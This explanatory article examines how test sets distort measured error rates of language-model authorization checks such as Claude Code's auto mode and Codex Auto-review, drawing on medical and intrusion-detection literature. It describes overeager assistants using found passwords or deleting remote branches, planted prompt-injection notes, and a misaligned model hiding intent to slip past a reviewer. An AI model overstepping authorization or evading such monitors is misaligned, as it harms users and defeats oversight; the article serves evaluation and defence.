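# How test cases differ from real tool use in evaluating LLM authorization checks

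## What an authorization check does and how its errors are counted

An assistant built on a language model can do more than produce text if its developer gives it tools. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and change the files of a software project, run commands on the user's computer and send requests over the network. Such an assistant sometimes attempts something its user would not have approved. Until recently, much of the protection came from asking the user before each risky step. In spring 2026, both companies began to offer a second language model that answers in the user's place, and they published figures for how often it errs. How well those figures apply to everyday work depends on the cases used to calculate them.

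### Tools, tool calls and permission prompts

A tool is an operation outside the model that the model can request, such as reading a file, sending an email or running a command in a shell (a text interface for controlling a computer). A tool call is a single request to run a tool. It consists of the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values for the tool to use, such as a file path or the recipient of a payment.

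*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes the exchange between model and tools as a loop. At step *t*, the model receives a context *h*ₜ containing the user's request and all earlier calls and their results. It returns a reply and a set *C*ₜ of proposed calls, which may be empty. A controller outside the model passes a subset *E*ₜ of these calls to the tools. The results are added to the context, and the loop repeats until the model proposes no more calls. An authorization check is a language model that operates between *C*ₜ and *E*ₜ. Before a call runs, the check allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user.

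The older arrangement is the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or deny one tool call. When Anthropic launched its check in March 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users therefore could not start a long task and walk away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives approval fatigue as a motive for the change, meaning that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by working in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a command can reach, but a sandbox needs new configuration for each new capability. They could also turn the prompts off, which left them without protection.

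*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why an authorization check might use a language model rather than fixed rules. Alice asks her assistant to refund Bob $1,500. While reading her transactions, the assistant finds a note, planted by an attacker named Eve, telling it to send the $1,500 to Eve. A rule that permits the payment tool permits both transfers, and a rule that told them apart would have to name every legitimate payee in advance. A language model can compare the recipient with what Alice asked for. However, *MetaPermit* also points out that such a model may reach different verdicts on nearly identical tasks, and that a well-made note could mislead the check as easily as the assistant.

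### One request through auto mode

Anthropic's check is called auto mode. In one case Anthropic uses to illustrate it, adapted from an internal incident log, a user asked the assistant to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel line of work in a project's history. Git, the program that keeps the history, can store branches on the user's own machine (local branches) and on a server that colleagues share (remote branches). According to Anthropic, the assistant listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match some of them, and issued a command to delete those.

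Most of what an assistant does before such a command never reaches the classifier, Anthropic's term for the model that does the checking. For example, the assistant might first open the project's contributor guide to learn how the team names its branches. Tools that read or search files cannot change anything, so they are on a fixed allowlist and run without a check. Users can also add their own rules. Auto mode keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, but suspends those broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because the most damaging commands would otherwise bypass the classifier.

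Suppose the assistant next corrects a page in the project that describes its branches. Auto mode also allows edits inside the project folder without review. Anthropic reasons that routine coding should not have to wait for a classifier and that users can review these edits afterwards through version control. According to Anthropic's current documentation, writes to certain protected paths are an exception and do go to the classifier.

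Under the March design, the classifier receives shell commands such as this deletion, along with web fetches, calls to external services and changes to files outside the project. It works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags the call, a second stage reads the same input, with only the last instruction changed, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Auto mode blocks a call only if both stages flag it.

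The classifier receives only the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls. Auto mode removes the assistant's own prose so that the assistant cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool results because hostile text enters through them. Anthropic acknowledges that if a command names a job the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the assistant looked the name up or invented it. In the branch case, the classifier receives the user's four words and the assistant's commands, but not the list of branches the server returned or any reason the assistant gave for thinking they were old.

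The classifier's instructions distinguish an action the user authorized from one that is only related to the user's goal. Whatever the assistant chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Anthropic's reasons for blocking this deletion are that the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. In its configuration guide, Anthropic explains that a general request to "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, a command that overwrites shared history, whereas "force-push this branch" does. By the same logic, a user who had named the remote branches and asked for their deletion would have authorized it.

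After a block, the session continues. The assistant receives the denial as if it were the result of the call, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode escalates to the user.

Anthropic has changed the classifier since March, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default model is now Claude Sonnet 5, and the input now includes the project's standing instructions to the assistant but leaves out read-only lookups. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds that the classifier receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. Error rates from March therefore describe an older version of the classifier than the one many users have today.

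Codex has a counterpart, Auto-review, which checks a narrower set of actions. Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit within a specified folder and run local commands without asking. Auto-review examines only requests to go beyond those limits. Deleting remote branches needs network access, which the default sandbox withholds, so Auto-review would examine that command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the proportions with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI: 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, 720 went to the reviewer, and the reviewer denied 7. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer usually also receives tool outputs and the assistant's visible messages, which auto mode's classifier does not.

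### Why an assistant takes a dangerous action

A dangerous action is a tool call that a check should block because it is harmful or exceeds what the user authorized. Anthropic distinguishes four causes of such actions.

The assistant may be overeager. It understands the goal and is trying to help, but it takes a step the user would not have approved, such as using a password it happened to find or deleting something that was in the way. Anthropic considers these actions tricky to catch because they look like ordinary problem-solving carried a little too far. The assistant may also make an honest mistake about the facts, such as taking a shared database for a test copy or a colleague's branch for its own. The third cause is injected instructions, which come from an outsider, as in Eve's note to Alice's assistant. The resulting call may differ from the legitimate one in a single argument.

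The remaining cause is misalignment, where the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, although it tests each new model for it. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review to guard against misalignment, because a model that hides its intentions may submit a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

A check can block a bad call without knowing what caused it, but the cause matters when testing the check because it affects what the call looks like. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, for which it had examples from internal testing. A test made up of planted instructions measures how the classifier handles bad calls with a different cause.

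### Counting the errors

A check can err by blocking a benign call or allowing a dangerous one. To count these errors, a tester needs a set of calls, each with a reference label of "benign" or "dangerous" to compare with the check's decision. The following table shows invented results for 100 calls.

| Kind of call | Reference label | Calls | Check allows | Check blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as running the project's tests | Benign | 80 | 80 | 0 |
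| Alarming in form but requested, such as deleting a branch the user named | Benign | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Plainly harmful, such as sending passwords to a stranger's website | Dangerous | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Close to the request, such as deleting remote branches after "clean up old branches" | Dangerous | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The false positive rate is the share of benign calls that the check blocks, here 3 of 90, or 3.3%. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, here 3 of 10, or 30%. Combining the two into a single accuracy figure would hide how many dangerous actions get through. This check gives the right verdict on 94 of 100 calls, but a check that allowed every call would be right on 90. The base rate is the share of dangerous actions among all calls, 10% in the table.

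The case mix is the proportion of easier and harder cases among the benign calls or among the dangerous ones. Of the dangerous actions in the table, four are easy and six are hard. The check catches all of the easy ones and half of the hard ones, so its 30% miss rate is a weighted average of 0% for easy actions and 50% for hard ones.

The test distribution is the set of proportions in which the different kinds of call appear in a test set (80, 10, 4 and 6 in a hundred). The deployment distribution is the corresponding set of proportions in actual use. The Codex snapshot gives a partial view of one deployment distribution. Its 7 denials in 10,000 actions suggest a base rate far below the table's 10%, although a denial doesn't prove that an action was dangerous and the reviewer may have missed some dangerous actions.

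Reference labels can depend on how the tester interprets the user's request. The six branch deletions count as dangerous because the user may have meant only the local branches. A tester who read the request more broadly would label them benign. The false negative rate would then fall from 30% to zero and the false positive rate would rise to about 6%, even though the check's verdicts would be the same.

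The rates also depend on which calls the tester counts. Seven denials are about 1% of the actions that Auto-review examined but 0.07% of all the actions in the snapshot. The same choice affects the count of missed dangers in Auto mode, where edits inside the project never reach the classifier. If such an edit does harm, it is a false negative for a tester who scores the whole system, but a tester who scores only the classifier leaves it out.

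Auto mode's second stage, which reasons about the actions that the fast filter flags, can reduce needless blocks but can also add misses. Suppose the filter clears a share *m*₁ of dangerous actions, and the reasoning stage clears a share *m*₂ of the dangerous actions that the filter flagged. The false negative rate of the two stages together is *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂, which is never lower than the filter's own rate, *m*₁. If the filter flags a share *f*₁ of benign calls and the reasoning stage upholds a share *f*₂ of those flags, the combined false positive rate is *f*₁*f*₂, which is never higher than *f*₁.

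Anthropic put auto mode's false negative rate at 17% on overeager actions from its own employees' sessions. Within weeks, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a rate of 81% for the same product in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, on a set of tasks that included cleaning up old branches. They attribute the gap to a fundamentally different workload and see no contradiction between the figures, which leaves open how different cases could change the rate so much.

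## How a mismatched test set changes the measured error rates

One check can miss 17% of one set of dangerous actions and 81% of another. Physicians found the same problem with diagnostic tests in the 1970s, and computer-security researchers later found it with intrusion alarms and malware scanners.

### Base rate and precision

Suppose a share *p* of all calls are dangerous, and a check misses a share *m* of the dangerous calls and blocks a share *f* of the benign ones. Out of all calls, it rightly blocks *p*(1 − *m*) and wrongly blocks (1 − *p*)*f*. Precision is the share of blocks that are right:

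precision = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Anthropic published a 17% false negative rate for auto mode, along with a 0.4% false positive rate on logged traffic. In a test set of 1,000 calls, half of them dangerous, a check with these rates blocks 415 of the 500 dangerous calls and 2 of the 500 benign ones. Its precision is 415/417, or 99.5%. If 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous in everyday use, then among 100,000 calls the check blocks 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 of the 99,900 benign ones. Precision drops to 83/483, or about 17%, although neither error rate has changed. The table shows the same calculation for other base rates, per 100,000 calls.

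| Base rate | Dangerous calls blocked | Benign calls blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 41,500 | 200 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 8,300 | 360 | 95.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 67.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2.0% |

The share of correct verdicts rises instead, from 91.3% at a base rate of 1 in 2 to 99.6% at 1 in 1,000, because nearly all calls are benign at the lower rate and the check rarely errs on those. At low base rates, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. Halving the miss rate to 8.5% would raise precision at 1 in 1,000 from 17% to only 19%, while halving the false positive rate to 0.2% would raise it to 29%.

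Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to programs that detect computer break-ins. He imagined an installation that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 are signs of an attack. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, only about two thirds of its alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms. He had no measured base rate and acknowledged that his probabilities were subjective.

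His worry applies only partly to authorization checks. Anthropic estimates that a false positive in auto mode usually makes the assistant retry once, so a precision of 17% does less harm there than it would if a person had to investigate every block. Low precision would matter more for a check that refers suspicious calls to the user. If 1 call in 1,000 were dangerous, the user would answer nearly six prompts for each dangerous call it caught, and the approval fatigue that the check was supposed to relieve could return.

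*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this effect with real data, using classifiers that detect malicious Android apps. Estimates put malware at between 6% and 18.8% of apps, and the researchers chose 10% as realistic. An earlier classifier, MaMaDroid, got its best published score on data that were 86% malware. The score was *F*₁, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of malware the classifier catches (one minus the false negative rate). When Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid mostly on malware from one year and tested it on apps from the next two, *F*₁ was 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malware and 0.30 when 10% were. They varied the proportion by randomly removing harmless apps while keeping all the malware, so recall stayed constant and the higher score came entirely from precision.

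Some evaluations still use test sets with very high base rates. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) evaluates detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its safety rules. One of its datasets is 55% attacks and another is 97%. A detector that flagged every prompt in the second dataset would have a precision of 97%.

### Case mix

A change in case mix alters the error rates themselves. If *w*ₖ is the share of dangerous actions that belong to kind *k*, and *m*ₖ is the rate at which the check misses that kind, the overall false negative rate is:

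*m* = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + …

Anthropic also reported that auto mode missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data. If these attempts are treated as the obvious cases, a tester who collected 80 leaks for every 20 overeager actions would measure a miss rate of 0.8 × 5.7% + 0.2 × 17%, or about 8%. With 10 leaks for every 90 overeager actions, the measured miss rate for the same check would double to 0.1 × 5.7% + 0.9 × 17%, or about 16%.

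A weighted average cannot exceed its largest component, so no mix of these leaks and these overeager actions could produce the 81% miss rate that Ji and colleagues reported. For the mix of cases to explain the gap, their test would have to include another kind of action that auto mode handles much worse. Even if the check missed every action of that kind, they would need to make up at least 77% of the dangerous actions to raise the total from 17% to 81%. The other possible explanations are differences in which calls were counted or in how the limits of the user's permission were defined.

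A hand-built set of benign calls can make the false positive rate look too high or too low. Suppose a check blocks 0.1% of routine calls and 10% of calls that look alarming but that the user asked for (both rates are invented). If 3% of benign calls in actual use look alarming, the false positive rate is 0.97 × 0.1% + 0.03 × 10%, or about 0.4%. A tester who wants to challenge the check might make half the benign cases alarming and measure 5%. Another might use only file listings and test runs as benign cases and measure 0.1%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a miss rate of 17%, the correct precision is 17%, but the first tester would predict under 2% and the second 45%.

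Physicians call this problem spectrum bias. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a diagnostic test may look better than it is unless the study includes a broad enough range of both diseased and healthy people. They thought better study design might have prevented the early optimism and later disillusionment about the carcinoembryonic antigen and nitro-blue tetrazolium blood tests. The effect can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which diagnostic accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in the comparison studies.

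*Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, describes case–control sampling, in which researchers recruit sick people and healthy people separately. The proportion of sick people in such a study doesn't show how common the disease is, and the recruits tend to be clearer cases than a clinic would see. Building a test set by hand closely resembles this design. The test writer decides in advance which calls are dangerous and then writes them, so the writer also sets the base rate and may never include doubtful cases.

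In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) examined how weak design affected the results of 184 studies of 218 tests. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Studies that did not describe their population reported ratios about 1.4 times as high as studies that did, and Lijmer and colleagues concluded that unrepresentative patients were among the flaws most likely to exaggerate accuracy. According to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, researchers widely recognise that precision depends on the base rate, but often fail to acknowledge that sensitivity (the medical term for recall) depends on how severe the disease is in the people tested.

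In 1998 and 1999, the Lincoln Laboratory at MIT compared intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Because real network records were sensitive, the laboratory synthesized both the ordinary traffic and the attacks. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh objected that the false alarm rate depends mainly on the ordinary traffic and the detection rate mainly on the attacks, so both had to resemble what a system would encounter in real use. The laboratory claimed that its traffic was similar to samples from Air Force bases, but published little to support this beyond a match in the word statistics of emails. McHugh argued that nobody could tell whether the measured rates were accurate, and that the evaluation seemed to favour systems that could be tuned to a known mix of traffic and attacks.

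He also passed on a warning from Stephen Moshier, an early researcher in spotting words in recorded speech. Moshier's group had used test recordings mainly to compare techniques, and found that the outcome of a comparison generally changed with a different set of recordings. The group had expected comparisons to hold even if the absolute figures did not. Results became stable only after the group greatly enlarged its database.

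### Prompt classifiers on unfamiliar data

Researchers have recently measured these effects in classifiers that screen prompts. The experiments show how much the choice of test data can change the results. But the classifiers' error rates are weak evidence of how often an authorization check errs, because a prompt classifier does not judge whether a user authorized a particular tool call.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreak detectors that score each prompt and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that 5% of a curated collection of benign instructions would exceed it, then applied it to benign prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on which of four language models it was attached to. Real users' prompts tended to score higher than the curated ones. The curated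 sample had only 200 prompts, so chance could have pushed the rate up to about 9%, but most of the results were above that. The bias could also go the other way. Another detector, HiddenDetect, flagged only 2.6% of one set of real users' prompts when attached to the model Mistral.

The threshold set on curated prompts also inflated MTK's measured detection of attacks. With Llama 2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve families of jailbreak, while flagging 23.6% of real users' benign prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on real-user prompts instead, false positives fell to 5.4% and average detection fell to 57%. Detection then varied widely by family. MTK caught 96% of a collection of jailbreaks found in the wild but 3% of attacks that use Zulu, so a tester could report almost any miss rate by choosing which families to include.

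Their results are also relevant to McHugh's concern about tuning. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of reference examples. When the researchers replaced some of the malicious examples with ones resembling a single attack family, detection of that family with Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, the same change reduced the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and did not improve detection of the targeted family. A developer who improves a check against the attacks in one test set may therefore weaken it against other attacks.

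*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested how well classifiers detect attacks in prompts from sources absent from their training data. Fomin assembled about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, as is usual, a classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt) of 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912. At a fixed threshold, false positive rates ranged from 0.4% on a set of general instructions to 17.4% on Enron emails, and detection rates ranged from 43% to 99% across the datasets that contain only attacks.

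One suspected cause is that several datasets are entirely malicious and several entirely benign, so a classifier can label a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy. This explanation is unproven, because removing the 14 internal features that seemed to depend on particular datasets barely changed the AUC, and Fomin does not claim that those features cause the gap. The same problem could still arise in a test set that combines hand-written dangerous calls with benign calls from a log, since the two halves may differ in style as well as in danger.

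Part of the study used a language model as the judge, which is closer to how authorization checks work. When Fomin instructed Llama 3.1 8B to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% of attacks hidden in outside data and wrongly flagged 18.9% of benign prompts. Its false positive rate was 40.6% on one general dataset and 91.1% on a set of harmless emails. Llama 3.1 8B is small by current standards, and a stronger model's false positive rate may vary less between datasets.

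The comparison of existing products supports Moshier's warning. Meta's LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests, while PromptGuard 2, another Meta filter, caught 36.7%. On jailbreaks, PromptGuard 2 caught 48.5% and LlamaGuard 28.9%. LlamaGuard would therefore score higher overall on a test set with equal numbers of each, but PromptGuard 2 would come out ahead if there were nine jailbreaks for every plainly harmful request.

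### Wrong reference labels

The calculations so far treat every reference label as correct. When dangerous calls are rare, benign calls mislabelled as dangerous can outnumber them even if the labelling error rate is low. In the earlier example of 100,000 calls, 100 of them dangerous, suppose the labeller mistakes 0.5% of the benign calls for dangerous ones. About 600 calls are then labelled dangerous, of which 500 are benign. The check blocks 83 of the truly dangerous calls and 2 of the mislabelled ones, so it appears to miss 515 out of 600, or 86%, although its true miss rate is still 17%.

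In general, let *q* be the share of calls labelled dangerous that really are. If the labeller's mistakes have nothing to do with the check's verdicts, and the labeller overlooks no particular kind of dangerous call, then

measured false negative rate = *qm* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)

In the example, *q* is only one sixth. With 500 dangerous and 500 benign calls, the same labeller would add two or three wrong cases to the 500, and the measured rate would be 17.4%. On this point, a balanced test set is better than a random sample of traffic.

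Labelling errors that coincide with the check's own errors make the check look better. Suppose the labeller accepts the same vague requests as permission that the check accepts, and so marks 10 of its 17 misses as benign. The check now appears to miss 7 of 90 dangerous actions, or 8%. The other ten are counted among nearly 100,000 benign calls, where they have almost no effect on the false positive rate. For a similar reason, Ransohoff and Feinstein insisted that nobody should establish the true diagnosis while knowing the test result. Lijmer and colleagues found that the diagnostic odds ratio was about 1.3 times as high when the person reading the reference test knew the result of the test under study. A fallible reference is a separate concern, which Kohn, Carpenter and Newman list as "imperfect gold standard bias" in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*.

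Some researchers avoid doubtful labels by leaving out ambiguous cases. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as harmless if no antivirus program flagged it and as malware if at least four did. They excluded the roughly 13% in between because classifiers designed around a different cutoff would have been at a disadvantage. Excluding ambiguous cases makes the labels more reliable but also changes the mix of cases. If a fifth of dangerous actions are ambiguous, and a check misses half of those and 8.75% of the clear ones, its overall miss rate is 17%. A test without the ambiguous actions would measure a miss rate of 8.75%.

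### Which changes leave the error rates intact

To separate the effects, we write *x* for a call together with its context and *L* for the rule that labels each *x* benign or dangerous. The false negative rate covers only calls where *L*(*x*) is "dangerous", and the false positive rate covers only calls where it is "benign".

If only the proportion of dangerous calls changes, both error rates stay the same. This is why recall stayed constant when Pendlebury and colleagues removed harmless apps at random. A tester can therefore use the same two error rates at a new base rate and recompute precision with the formula above.

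If the mix of calls within a class changes, that class's overall error rate generally changes too. If the kinds of call are defined narrowly enough, the error rate for each kind stays the same, so reweighting those rates can correct the result. "Overeager action" may be too broad, because it covers both deleting a colleague's branch and borrowing a password, and a check may be much better at catching one than the other.

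A change in what counts as authorized alters *L* itself and can change all of the rates, even for a single kind of call, as happened when a broader reading of "clean up old branches" made the branch deletions benign. A company's policy can have the same effect. By default, auto mode trusts only the repository in which the user is working, but Anthropic lets an organisation add its own storage and internal services to the trusted list. An upload to company storage may therefore be a leak at one firm and normal work at another. Telling the classifier about the policy may change its verdicts, but an unwritten understanding among colleagues changes only the labels. The tester then has to label the calls again, because adjusting the proportions cannot correct for changed labels. The definition of harm can also change the labels. In a manual audit, Tehabsim and colleagues found that only 3 of 40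 model outputs counted as harmful under the HarmBench benchmark met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

In practice, the base rate seldom changes alone. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* argues that sensitivity and specificity usually vary with how common a disease is, because many diseases lie on a continuum from clearly absent to clearly present. A population with more disease may also have more severe disease, which is easier to detect. Permission also varies by degree, from steps the user clearly asked for to steps the user would clearly have refused.

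A better assistant could lower the base rate of dangerous calls while raising the check's false negative rate. Suppose an assistant makes 100 dangerous calls in every 100,000, of which 80 are obvious leaks and 20 are overeager actions. If the check misses each kind at auto mode's published rates, its overall false negative rate is about 8%. An improved assistant might make only 20 of the leaks but still take all 20 overeager actions. The base rate would fall to 40 in 100,000, and the check's false negative rate would rise to about 11%. Users would still be safer, because the check would miss fewer than 5 dangerous calls per 100,000 instead of about 8.

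## What hand-built test sets contain

A tester might score an authorization check with one of several published collections of tool-use cases. *SafeToolBench* (Xia, Wang et al., 2025) tests whether a model notices, before any tool runs, that an instruction is risky. *RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025) tampers with the inputs and outputs of an assistant's tools and records whether the attack works. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, which measures how often an assistant picks a more powerful tool than its task needs. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) counts the tools an assistant calls beyond those the request requires.

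Only SafeToolBench tests a model in the role of an authorization check. The other three measure what the assistant does, so a tester would have to collect and label the resulting calls before using them to score a check.

| Test set | Size | Source of the cases | Share dangerous | Tools | Ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeToolBench | 1,200 instructions | GPT-4o, with manual corrections | All | Invented apps in 16 domains | Dropped unless three annotators agreed |
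| RAS-Eval | 80 tasks, 3,802 attacks on them | Templates, combined automatically | 98% if pooled | 75 listed, 29 with attack templates | Few, because tasks are simple by design |
| ToolPrivBench | 544 scenarios | Synthesized from domain and risk patterns | Under 10% to 65% of scenarios, depending on the assistant | Six invented tools per scenario | Discarded |
| OverAct | 720 episodes | 240 labelled episodes, then paraphrases | Depends on the assistant, about 0.7 excess calls per episode | Six in each of eight domains | Kept, with a strict literal rule |

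### Cases written to go wrong

SafeToolBench contains no benign instructions, so it can measure a check's false negative rate but not its false positive rate, and a check that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Xia and colleagues had GPT-4o invent apps and their functions, write risky instructions for them, and fill in the tool calls to carry them out. GPT-4o then scored each instruction for risk from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped anything below 7 and kept only what all three annotators accepted, discarding about 30% of the samples overall. The risk filter also affects the false negative rate, because the remaining instructions average 8.23 out of 10 and an action only slightly beyond what the user asked for would probably have scored too low to be kept.

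The labels also follow a different standard from auto mode's. In one example, a user asks the assistant to download a medical report and send it to a group of colleagues. Xia and colleagues treat this as a privacy risk. But the user named both the document and the recipients, so a check for user authorization could reasonably allow the call. SafeToolBench would count that verdict as a miss. A tester who wanted to measure authorization would have to relabel such cases.

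ToolPrivBench puts pressure on the assistant by making narrow tools fail. Each scenario offers three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six could finish the task. Yang and colleagues made calls to the narrow tools return temporary faults, such as connection errors, and watched the assistant for up to five turns. They counted a scenario as over-privileged if the assistant used a broad tool while a narrow one remained untried. GPT-5.2 did this in 53 of the 544 scenarios (about 10%). It chose a broad tool straight away in only 5 scenarios (0.9%), and in the other 48 it did so after one or two failures. The rate in ordinary use would therefore depend heavily on how often narrow tools fail, which the benchmark does not measure. The assistant also has permission to use all six tools, so choosing a broad one is unnecessary but not always unauthorized.

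RAS-Eval's attacks are more direct. Some overwrite the arguments of a tool call, and others replace the result a tool returns. The tester makes an overwritten call dangerous, and the call may look quite unlike the overeager actions that auto mode was tuned to catch.

### Quotas and multiplied templates

SafeToolBench has 300 instructions for each of four kinds of harm: privacy leaks, property damage, physical injury, and bias or offensiveness. Within each kind, 150 instructions involve a single app and 150 involve several. Physical injury therefore makes up a quarter of the dangerous cases, a share that would be surprising for a coding assistant, and it has the same weight in an overall miss rate from this set.

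In OverAct, a third of the requests are precise, a third moderately specific and a third vague. Zhang and colleagues found that assistants called almost exactly the necessary tools when the request was precise, and 2.7 times as many when it was vague. An average over the whole set therefore depends partly on the decision to make a third of the requests vague.

The weights in RAS-Eval come from a formula. Fu and colleagues wrote one direct and one indirect group of attacks for each of 29 tools, which makes 58 groups of templates. A task that uses *n* tools has 2*n* places for an attack, and every combination of at least one attack counts as a separate case. The maximum number of cases from one task is therefore:

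2²ⁿ − 1

A task with one tool can produce 3 cases, a task with two tools 15, and a task with four tools 255. One four-tool task can therefore carry as much weight in the final score as 85 single-tool tasks. The researchers planned to make most tasks short because, they write, real deployments mostly involve one to three tool calls, and this weighting works against that plan. They also state that the benchmark's tool frequencies closely mirror real use, but the only evidence they give is the benchmark's own frequencies.

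The multiplication also makes the set look more varied than it is. Of the 3,802 attacks, 3,483 involve exposing sensitive information and 3,456 involve command injection (one attack can count under both), while 6 involve reaching a file outside the permitted folder. A check that fails on one template may fail on hundreds of related cases, so the margin of error is wider than it would be for 3,802 independent cases. OverAct has a milder form of the same problem, since its 720 episodes are rewordings of 240.

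### Tidy tools, complete requests and invented users

Most tools in these sets do one thing and are named for it. When a user of OverAct's imaginary bank asks to "check my balance", the correct response is a single call to get_checking_balance. A check could judge many such calls from the tool's name. Claude Code does much of its work through a shell, where the same tool can list a folder or delete remote branches depending on the command, so a check has to interpret the arguments. ToolPrivBench's choice between a narrow tool and a broad one also has no close equivalent in a shell, because the same tool serves both purposes.

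Even data made for authorization checks can have this limitation. In *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI*, El Helou, Ryder and colleagues at Cisco (2026) describe a check that compares the user's task with the requested tool's name and description. To create test data, they started from a tool and had a model write a task for it, so every task has at least one suitable tool. The unsuitable tools come from either the same server as the original tool or a different one, and those from a different server are likely to be easy to reject. The labels apply to tools and ignore arguments, so a refund to Bob and a payment to Eve would receive the same label.

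The requests are also well specified. Xia and colleagues removed every instruction that lacked a value the tools needed. A request like "Clean up old branches" does not say which branches, so an assistant may delete more than the user intended. Requiring complete requests therefore excludes many situations in which an assistant has to guess how far its permission extends.

People who build test sets tend to remove disputed cases during labelling. ToolPrivBench's reviewers discarded scenarios in which the difference in privilege was ambiguous. El Helou and colleagues asked five language models to label each pair of task and tool, sent many of the disputed pairs to five human annotators, and kept only those on which all five people agreed. If all five models judged that a supposedly unsuitable tool from the same server did suit the task, the researchers changed its label to suitable. When the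 models are all wrong, the wrong label therefore counts as correct, and a check built on one of those models would get credit for making the same mistake.

OverAct is the exception, because it keeps vague requests and labels them by a strict rule. Only the tools that the user's literal words require count as authorized. If two sets of tools are equally small, the one that touches fewer kinds of personal data is correct. Two annotators applied the rule to the original 240 episodes and disagreed on 22, which they settled by discussion. This high agreement indicates that the rule is clear, though users may still have a different view of what they authorized. Zhang and colleagues make claims only about what the user's words entail, not about what the user would want or what a company's policy permits. The three wordings of an episode also share one answer, so a vague request has the same short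 list of permitted tools as the precise version.

Nearly all the users in these sets are fictional, and a language model wrote many of them. El Helou and colleagues had models write whole conversations leading up to a tool call. According to *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), prompting a model for test cases tends to produce obvious, well-anticipated failures and to leave out rarer but equally valid situations. Model-written cases may also be recognisable by their style when a tester mixes them with logged calls, much as Fomin's classifier could recognise a prompt's source.

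### A set chosen for its difficulty

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, collected 538 real tools from 36 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to outside services. Yan chose 120 of these for evaluation, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes tools and some for calibration. Three people independently labelled what each tool can do (such as delete, send or spend), how sensitive its data are, and whether it affects anyone besides the user. They worked only from the tool's name, description and list of inputs.

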